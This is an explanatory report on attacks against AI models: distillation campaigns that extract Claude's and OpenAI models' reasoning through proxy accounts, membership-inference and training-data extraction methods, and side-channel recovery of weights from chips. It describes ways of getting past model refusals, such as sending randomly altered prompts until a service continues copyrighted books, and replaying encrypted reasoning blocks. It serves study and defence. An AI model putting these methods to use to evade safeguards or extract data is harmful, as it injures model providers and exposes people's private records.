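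- MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, aimed at coding and the use of tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.
- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for more than 3.4 million, covering coding, data analysis, computer vision and software that operates a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
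- DeepSeek accounted for more than 150,000. Besides grading, it had Claude write versions of answers on politically sensitive subjects that would satisfy Chinese censors.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts. That figure had grown several times over by September, when Anthropic reported new totals for five companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company did |
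|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the replies |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers, mostly programmers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected and cleaned reasoning to train its GLM models |
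| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Reran its own users' sessions through Claude |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. The figures also measure traffic rather than training data. Many of Moonshot's exchanges served customers who thought they were using Kimi, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary assistant while developing its own training systems.

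The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning the same month, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. They list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets.

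The advisory's dates can't all be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later released new versions of V3, which may explain some of the list.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, beginning in the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern, from more than 4,000 users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. These numbers are much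 smaller than Anthropic's, but they count only attempts to extract hidden reasoning and leave out the collection of ordinary answers. The requests averaged only about four per user over the two days, too few for any single account to look unusual.

### Proxy networks and second-hand conversations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese lab that wants access has to go through someone else. A trade of resellers known as "transfer stations" provides this access. They open accounts in bulk with false identities, stolen or fake payment cards and stolen access keys, then pass their customers' requests through those accounts. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that when Anthropic banned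 accounts, others replaced them within hours.

Alibaba's campaign shows that banning only some of the accounts involved achieves little. After Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second group. At its peak, the campaign made nearly three million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one request every 100 seconds from each account on average. Some accounts in Alibaba's groups also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking an account to one lab does not show that all its requests came from that lab.

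Some labs get a model's answers from other people's conversations, so they don't need to send prompts themselves. Resellers often secretly save the conversations that pass through them and sell the records. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company SenseTime used transcripts bought from such resellers. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the service was meant to collect conversations.

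Other companies took their prompts from their own customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. Those customers believed a Kimi model was answering them, and some had submitted confidential company material. Xiaomi offered developers a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, then ran their saved sessions through Claude as the trial was ending.

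Bought and forwarded conversations are harder to detect than prompts written for distillation. Anthropic says it recognises a distillation campaign by its pattern of tens of thousands of similar prompts, sent from many accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill. Any one of those prompts may look harmless. A purchased log lacks this pattern because people asked the questions for their own reasons, and the log is sold after the provider has answered. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) therefore treats buying logs as the method that providers will find hardest to stop.

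### What the providers changed

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that attackers could recover the hidden reasoning, despite its encryption, by replaying an encrypted block outside the conversation it came from. The providers closed this route after discovering it themselves and hearing from outside researchers.

Anthropic described its wider response on 12 October. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explain its three parts in some detail.

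**Limits on moving reasoning.** The service ties a block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Older models with weaker protections can't read blocks from newer ones, and on several recent models only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Transcripts from a banned account are therefore less useful to the account that replaces it.

Two classifiers look for requests meant to extract the model's full reasoning, directly or indirectly. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1% and compares their strength to that of its safeguards against biological weapons.

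**Bans and charges.** The company connects signals from many accounts, such as payment methods, timing and similar wording. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start. Since 24 September it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, so that distillers pay for failed attempts.

Distillers now extract between a tenth and a hundredth as much reasoning as they did before, according to Anthropic's figures in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Reasoning is the most valuable material, but the figures cover only reasoning tokens that Anthropic recognises as extracted on its own service. Ordinary answers still leave the service, as do conversations that a reseller will later sell.

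OpenAI reports an even larger improvement on a different measure, the success rate of automated attacks that adapt to the defences and try to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. On average, 54.0% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OpenAI ran this test internally, so it shows only that the new safeguards resist the attacks the company thought of. Distillers keep looking for others. One lab that Anthropic observed tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

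Distillers can also change targets. Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged the protections there to be weaker. If a provider protects only its newest model, distillers can still copy from an older, slightly weaker one. This is one reason Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began in the spring to share information about distillation campaigns, and why the federal agencies recommend that cloud companies and resellers join in.

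The new rules also affect legitimate customers. Many programs shorten or rewrite the earlier part of a long conversation to save space, and the rules can make their requests fail. Developers can drop the affected reasoning instead, but the model then has to work without it. Anthropic's developer help page, *Preserved thinking*, warns that this can use many more output tokens. The restriction at first covered only accounts opened since 31 August, but with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, it covers every account.

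Even a low false-positive rate can also affect many people on a busy service. If the 0.1% applies to each request, a company that sends a million legitimate requests a month could have up to a thousand blocked, and might still be charged for some of them. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue on trillions of tokens of traffic. The agencies' advisory goes further and recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which could give a wrongly suspected customer worse answers with no error message.

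### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic attributes its February cases to specific companies with high confidence, citing matches in internet addresses and other technical data. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that MiniMax's traffic fitted its published product plans. Other companies in the industry had seen some of the same activity on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, but the account is specific enough for the accused companies to contest point by point.

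OpenAI discloses much less. It says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but that it does not know whether everyone involved belonged to one operation. Its post contains no technical evidence for the link, and the company told Johnson that it would not share more for security reasons. It also did not say how many of the users had ties to Moonshot or how many of the requests succeeded. Anthropic's findings about Moonshot make the accusation more plausible, but they concern a different service and can't establish who sent the 16,000 requests to OpenAI.

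Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Two months later, the federal advisory said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train K3. The advisory does not fully contradict Moonshot's denial, because a company can pre-train a model on its own data, use another model's outputs in post-training, and still say that distillation did not create it.

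On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the charges had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry is right about the technique, but that does not answer the claims about false identities and stolen payment cards. China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations to hold back Chinese AI.

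The Chinese companies' access is easier to establish than how much they gained from it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a researcher's newsletter post, treats the size of the gain as the central question. The federal agencies regard distillation as essential to the six companies' progress. Anthropic says its own tests produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, which is plausible because DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples from R1 to turn much smaller open models into capable reasoners. But nobody outside Alibaba can compare Qwen with a version trained without Claude's outputs. The companies making the accusations also have commercial reasons to attribute a cheaper rival's success to copying, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it already supported.

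### Is distillation theft?

No US statute defines distillation as theft, though American politicians and companies often call it that. *License to Distill*, an analysis on the website of the investment firm Variant, divides a provider's possible claims into copyright, breach of contract, and a mixed group of torts and other statutes.

Copyright law is poorly suited to stopping this copying, because US law protects works of human authorship and a model's answers have no human author in the usual sense. Contract law is better suited, since the providers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. But a lab that buys access or old conversations from a reseller may never have accepted those terms, and a US court judgment is hard to enforce against a company in China.

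A trade-secret claim depends on what was secret. The federal statute does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, and providers sell their models' answers to anyone who pays. Encrypted reasoning is a stronger candidate because the provider takes steps to hide it, and using false identities weakens a distiller's claim to have gained access honestly. The provider would still have to connect particular outputs to a rival model's abilities. Huxiu's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American policy, considers that connection difficult to prove. It also points out that prosecutors would struggle to use the computer-fraud law against people overseas.

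The argument that distillation isn't theft is therefore stronger for the training than for the way the campaigns got access, because using stolen cards and keys is a crime whatever the user does with the answers. Critics of the American companies say they trained their own models on pirated books and web pages without permission. Tom's Hardware raises this objection, and cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, though, so this may have been authorised distillation.

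US officials and lawmakers are considering sanctions over the copying of American models but have not yet imposed any. In an April memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The same month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider penalties under emergency economic powers or through the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. A House committee also wanted the department to assess DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for that list, according to the Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese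 firms*.

By July the House had passed the bill, according to Huxiu, and a White House memorandum had classed foreign distillation campaigns as a threat to national security. A milder bipartisan bill followed on 22 October. It would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass the Huizenga bill and pursue Entity List sanctions against the labs (Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). A listing could make it harder for a lab to buy American technology, but it wouldn't stop the lab from querying Claude or GPT through a reseller under somebody else's name.

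## What can a model's answers reveal about its training data?

A model's answers can reveal records from its training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis. Other attacks reconstruct a typical member of a class, such as one person's face, or get a language model to repeat training text word for word. These attacks all target training data, not what customers are currently typing, which leaks in other ways.

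### Why training records stand out

Training lowers a model's loss by raising its confidence in the right answers for its training records. A large network has enough weights to learn quirks of individual records as well as the general pattern, and those quirks don't help it with new records.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, compared how a CIFAR-10 image classifier performed on its training images and on new ones. It classified 99.94% of the training images and 93.63% of the new ones correctly. The gap in average loss was much larger, with 0.0032 on training images and 0.2272 on new ones, 71 times as high. These losses mean that the classifier was typically 99.7% confident of the right class for a training image and about 80% confident for a new one.

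Unusual training records are the easiest to detect. A model can recognise an ordinary photograph of a cat without having trained on it, but it is unlikely to label a cat "truck" with confidence unless its training data contained that mislabelled photograph. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) added 1,000 randomly labelled images to a training set and found these images much easier to detect than ordinary ones.

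### Comparing models with and without the record

Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference against machine-learning models in 2017. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target. Because they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, they could teach another classifier to recognise training records from a model's outputs. A simpler attack treats every record with a low loss as a training record. This can wrongly flag easy records, such as a clear picture of a ship, which get a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

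The likelihood-ratio test of Carlini and colleagues corrects for this by judging each record separately:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. Get each model's confidence p in the record's right label, and convert it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to the models trained without it.
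4. Query the target model and convert its confidence in the same way. Divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.

A high ratio suggests that the example was in the training data. Suppose the target is 97% confident about a photograph, so φ is about 3.5, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the photograph is unusual, the "with" models might average 4 and the "without" models 1. The ratio is then about 20, which is strong evidence that the target was trained on the photograph. If the photograph is easy, the averages might be 4 and 3.5, giving a ratio of 0.88, and the same 97% confidence is almost no evidence either way.

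Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models, each taking six minutes to train, and 18 queries to the target per image. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members, the test identified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members, compared with 0.3% for the method of Shokri and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it identified 27.6%. The test worked just as well when the attacker's data did not overlap with the target's. When the attacker guessed the wrong architecture, the share of members identified fell only from 5% to 4% in one test.

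### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to score membership-inference attacks by their accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members of the training set. An attack that labels low-loss examples as members is right about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 by this measure. But when Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where its guesses should be most reliable, only 48% were members. The attack did well on average because it was good at recognising non-members, which is of little use to someone trying to show that a patient's record was in the training data.

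Testing on an even mix of members and non-members also hides the effect of false alarms. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 (1%) are members. A test that catches 10% of members and falsely flags 0.1% of non-members would flag 10 members and about 10 non-members, so about half its accusations would be wrong. If 5,000 of the candidates were members, the same test would flag 500 members and 5 non-members, and 99% of its accusations would be right. An attack that is right about 60% of members and 60% of non-members would flag 60 members and 3,960 non-members when only 100 candidates are members, so fewer than 2% of its accusations would be right.

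Better training makes the attack even less effective. Jebreel and Sánchez reran the likelihood-ratio test on CIFAR-10 models whose developers took ordinary steps against overfitting, such as randomly varying the training images. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the share of training images the test identified fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. It fell to 0.5% when developers also started from a model already trained on other images. Accuracy on new images rose in both cases, to 94.1% and 97.0%.

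Those figures still depend on a threshold set with the target's own training records, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore also set thresholds using only the shadow models. With the steps against overfitting in place and 1% of candidates as members, about 67% of flagged records were members, but the figure varied widely between target models. That is weak evidence that any one person's record was in the training data, though it could help an investigator decide where to look.

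### Membership in a language model's data

Testing a large language model this way takes a lot of computation, because every shadow model is another language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and a billion parameters. They measured success by the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member; guessing would score 50%. When the models went through their training data once, as is common for large models, the score stayed below 70% at every size. For one model, the score rose from 57% after one pass to 80% after ten.

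Some earlier studies reported scores of about 80% for attacks on existing language models. But many of them used texts written before the model's training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members, so an attack could score well just by telling old writing from new.

Hayes and colleagues also found that a text can be identifiable as training data even when the model is unlikely to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts their test ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. They then calculated the model's chance of producing the next 50 tokens of each text when given the first 50. Even for the training text easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

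### Reconstructing a face

Model inversion starts from a class instead of a record. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes attacks that use the confidence values a model returns with its predictions. Against a face recogniser whose classes are named people, the attacker picks a name, starts from a blank or average image and repeatedly changes it to raise the model's confidence in that name. This is the same process as in a targeted evasion attack, except that the image should end up looking like that person.

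Model inversion produces an image of the features that a recogniser associates with a class, and this image need not match any training photograph. Carlini and colleagues say that inversion recovers aggregate details of a class rather than individual examples. For a class such as "cat", this reveals very little, but a face recogniser has one class per person, so even a blurred composite may identify someone.

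Later attacks produce sharper pictures using an image generator trained on public faces. *The Secret Revealer* reported that this improved identification accuracy by about 75% over earlier work. But the generator can make even a wrong face look realistic, so a sharp picture does not prove a leak. An image may also score highly by exploiting a weakness in the target, as an adversarial example does. *DiffMI* (2025) therefore checks its reconstructions on recognisers that were not used to make them.

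Checking reconstructions with a separate network helps but can also fail. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) shows reconstructions that such a network accepted with high confidence even though they lack the target person's visible features. Published success rates for inversion may therefore overstate how many faces an attacker could recover.

### Books from production models

A language model can memorise a passage, meaning store it in its weights, without readily producing it. Getting the passage out is called extraction. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and produced passages from its training data. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters.

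Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four language-model services in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each service the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Two services complied. The other two refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. They then repeatedly asked for more without supplying any further text from the book. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

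| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Altered prompts needed | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure reflects a safeguard at least as much as what the model had memorised. The settings also differed between services, so the table is a poor ranking of the models.

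This novel is not typical either. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily, and most of their runs still recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models were trained, and none of the models could continue it. Newer models have since replaced these, but the procedure still worked on some of the services when the 90-day notice to the providers ended in December 2025.

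### How long a match has to be

Fine-tuning a hosted model can also let customers extract text from its training data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. When fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced passages of up to about 460 words from other authors' books. The paper also reports that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

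The second figure is much weaker evidence. Cooper (*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, 2026) points out that the figure counts any five-word match, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, whereas researchers normally require about 37 words (50 tokens). The summaries also supply names, events and phrases that a capable model could reassemble into a match. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead, its score on *The Handmaid's Tale* still rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest copied passage stayed at 18 words.

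Cooper, who also worked on the book-extraction study, accepts that the long passages are genuine. In Liu and colleagues' tests on other authors, the average score was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the matched words were in runs of 50 words or more. Such runs therefore covered about 3% of a typical book, although they covered 68.9% of *Coraline* with GPT-4o. The method is also an awkward way to pirate a novel, because the attacker needs the book to write the summaries, and Cooper estimates that generating the text for 81 books cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone.

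Researchers can settle such disputes by running the same test on text the model can't have memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran this comparison on OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, the model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of training passages, but also for about 1.8% of comparable passages outside its training data. So about a quarter of the apparent extractions were just predictable text.

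The same comparison can reveal memorised text that no attacker could extract. For some books, a 50-token passage counted as memorised even if Llama 3.1 70B's chance of producing it was barely above one in 10²⁷.

### When the service hides its scores

The likelihood-ratio test in its usual form needs the model's confidence, so it doesn't work on a service that returns only labels. An attacker can instead use an image's distance from the decision boundary, because training tends to push the boundary away from training records. Label-only evasion methods can measure how far the image has to move before its label changes. The attacker can also shift or flip the image and count how often the label stays the same. Carlini and colleagues note that such attacks can match the average accuracy of attacks that use scores. They left open whether label-only attacks also work at low false-alarm rates,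 which is what matters for exposing individuals.

Inversion can also work from labels alone. The attacker tests points around the current image and moves away from those the model labels as someone else, until the image lies well inside the chosen person's class. Hiding scores does even less to prevent verbatim extraction, since Ahmed and colleagues recovered books from generated text alone.

### What differential privacy guarantees

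Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about a single record, however the service presents its answers. It requires some randomness in training. Let M(D) be the model that results from training on a data set D, and let D′ be the same data with one record added or removed. For every set S of possible models, the training method must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, no outcome can be more than 2.72 times as likely with the record as without it. This also limits membership inference. A test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 0.27% of members, regardless of the attacker's method or computing power. Among the 10,000 candidates with 100 members, such a test would wrongly flag about 10 non-members and correctly flag less than one member on average. Practical versions of the definition also allow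 a very small chance of failure.

Developers usually get this guarantee by changing the training algorithm. At each step, the changed algorithm calculates every record's effect on the weights separately, caps each effect at a fixed maximum, and adds random noise to the total. The extra calculations slow training, and the noise makes the model less accurate. Jebreel and Sánchez say these drawbacks have restricted the method's use in deployed systems, and they consider the guarantee meaningful only at ε of 1 or below. Ordinary steps against overfitting have much smaller drawbacks and can improve accuracy, but they give no guarantee against a better attack.

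The guarantee also weakens when the same information appears in many records. With ten copies of a text, the limit at ε = 1 is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. Differential privacy therefore suits a hospital with one record per patient better than a language model whose training data may contain many copies of a popular novel. A developer can remove duplicates first, or treat everything from one person as a single record, but larger records need more noise for the same ε.

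## What does physical access to a device give an attacker?

Someone who holds a device can sometimes copy the model stored on it. If the maker has protected the file, the attacker can put a small probe beside the chip and work out weights, layer settings or a user's words from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Researchers have done all of this in laboratories, but on the graphics chips that run larger models, they have recovered weights only from the first layer or two.

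### Copying the file

An app that runs a model offline has to include the model. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. About 41% of these had no protection for their models, so anyone could unpack the app and copy the file. The researchers also used simple techniques to extract models from 66% of the apps that did protect them with encryption or other methods.

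Those figures are more than five years old, and developers may have become more careful. But someone who controls the phone can still get around encryption. An ordinary processor can't compute with encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them first, and the attacker can then copy them from memory.

Separate AI hardware can also expose a model's weights. Memory chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, and a "cold boot" attack reads them in that interval. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, list an earlier attack of this kind that recovered weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator for neural networks. The attacker still had to work out the types and settings of the layers.

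An attacker who can copy the model file from the device gets the exact weights without querying the model. They need a harder method only if they can't get the file.

### Guessing a weight from its emissions

A chip uses a little current whenever a bit inside it switches between 0 and 1, and changing currents produce an electromagnetic field. The emissions therefore depend slightly on the numbers the chip is processing. Cryptographers have used this kind of leak since the 1990s to recover secret keys from smart cards. The same method, called correlation analysis, can recover a model's weights:

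1. Run the model on many known inputs and record the emissions each time. Each recording is called a trace.
2. Guess a value for one weight. For each input, calculate the number the chip would produce if the guess were right.
3. Predict the strength of the emission from that number. A common rule is to count the 1s in its binary form, or the bits that change when it replaces the previous number.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. Repeat for every possible value of the weight, and keep the guess with the highest correlation.

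For example, suppose the secret weight is 5 and the chip multiplies it by the inputs 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The table shows the number of 1s the attacker would predict for each of three guesses at the weight, along with invented measurements with a little noise.

| Input | Measured emission | Guess 3 | Guess 5 | Guess 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
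| 9 | 7.7 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 10.1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with the measurements | | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

The guess of 5 fits far better than the others. A guess of 10 would fit equally well, because doubling a number only shifts its binary digits one place to the left. Later steps of the calculation can distinguish 5 from 10.

The method is practical because a chip adds up a long sum one product at a time. It multiplies the first input by the first weight, then adds each later product in turn, holding a partial sum at each step. Once the attacker knows the first weight, the only unknown in the second partial sum is the second weight, so the attacker can guess the weights one at a time. Nine eight-bit weights therefore take 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, whereas guessing all nine together would take about 4.7 × 10²¹.

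### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

Batina and colleagues applied this method to neural networks in *CSI NN* (2019). They targeted microcontrollers, the small, slow processors found in household appliances, and recovered the structure and weights of small networks, although Kurian and colleagues note that extracting weights from the 32-bit chip failed. Later researchers attacked reprogrammable chips and specialised accelerators. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) reports that one of these attacks, NNLeak, extracted complete models by measuring power use.

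Graphics chips are harder to attack because they run many calculations at once, and each one adds noise to the measurement of the others. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers used in products such as drones and cameras. They removed the heat sinks and found that the best places for the probe were between capacitors near the chip. Before the attack, they studied an identical board to learn how Nvidia's software ordered the sums and when each weight affected the signal.

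Both boards ran EfficientNet, a standard image network. The older Jetson Nano stored weights as 16-bit numbers, and the newer Orin Nano used 8-bit numbers.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from the first two layers | 316, from the first layer |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to compute each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

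EfficientNet has millions of parameters. At six minutes per parameter, extracting a million would take one machine more than 11 years, but a thousand machines could finish in about four days. Horvath and colleagues say a full extraction was beyond their own computing resources but within those of a well-funded company or government.

More machines would help less on the Orin Nano. In deeper layers, the chip adds four products in a single step, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. An attacker could avoid this by finding inputs that set three of the four products to zero, but the researchers did not show that this works in deeper layers.

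*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the parts of newer Nvidia chips that do most of the arithmetic in large models. BarraCUDA had predicted the emissions of one thread, one of the many streams of calculation that the chip runs in parallel. But the chip runs threads in groups of 32, and in the layer that *Kraken* attacked, a group multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. *Kraken* therefore predicted the total emission from all 16, which matched the measurements much more closely.

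This method recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network on an Orin Nano. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, both far below the millions that BarraCUDA used. In one example, combining measurements from three moments when the chip used the same weight reduced the number to just over 10,000. The attacker still had to choose inputs that kept the other weights from contributing to each sum.

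### Finding the layer settings

BarraCUDA assumes that the attacker already knows the network's architecture, as most of the query-based attacks on weights do. TPUXtract can recover the architecture of models on Google's Edge TPU, a low-power accelerator. Its often-quoted accuracy of 99.91% is for layer settings, such as layer type, number of units and filter size, and it does not recover weights.

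The attack works through the network one layer at a time. Each layer has 5,530 possible combinations of settings. The attacker runs each combination on the chip, records the chip's emissions, and picks the combination whose emissions best match the hidden model's trace. This takes about three hours per layer, so the 28 layers of MobileNet V1, a small image network, would take three and a half days.

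Kurian and colleagues tested 18 published models with up to 242 layers. Most of the errors were small, such as reporting 963 units in a layer that had 965. But they assumed that the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers feed into each point where branches of the network join. They also used a development board that let them load their own models and marked the start of each run with a signal from one of its pins. A locked commercial product might not accept an attacker's models or provide that signal.

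### A signal through glass

All these attacks put the probe within millimetres of the electronics. A separate experiment in Kraken placed an antenna up to a metre from an Nvidia RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Recordings from 25 cm away clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated.

Recovering the weights was much harder. With the antenna 100 cm away and a sheet of glass in between, the researchers tried to find one weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven weights added in the same step. This left 5,106 candidates for each unknown weight. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

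The result shows that information about the weights reaches that far, but Horvath and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and say that exploiting the signal is "not yet practical". An attacker starting from nothing wouldn't know the other seven weights. The attacker also couldn't remove their effect by sending zeros, because a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers that the user can't choose.

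Extraction could become useful before anyone can copy a whole language model. Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. An attacker can download the open model and needs to recover only the extra weights.

### Reading what the user reads

People often run a model on their own device to keep their data private, but the user's data affects the chip's emissions as much as the weights do. Mohammadi and colleagues describe several attacks that reconstructed input images from the power use of reprogrammable chips. If a door camera's chip leaked in the same way, an attacker with a probe inside the case could recover visitors' faces without access to the stored pictures.

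A device can also leak text. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, as it ran Llama 3.2 1B. They recorded the model's last step for each token, which turns a list of 2,048 internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

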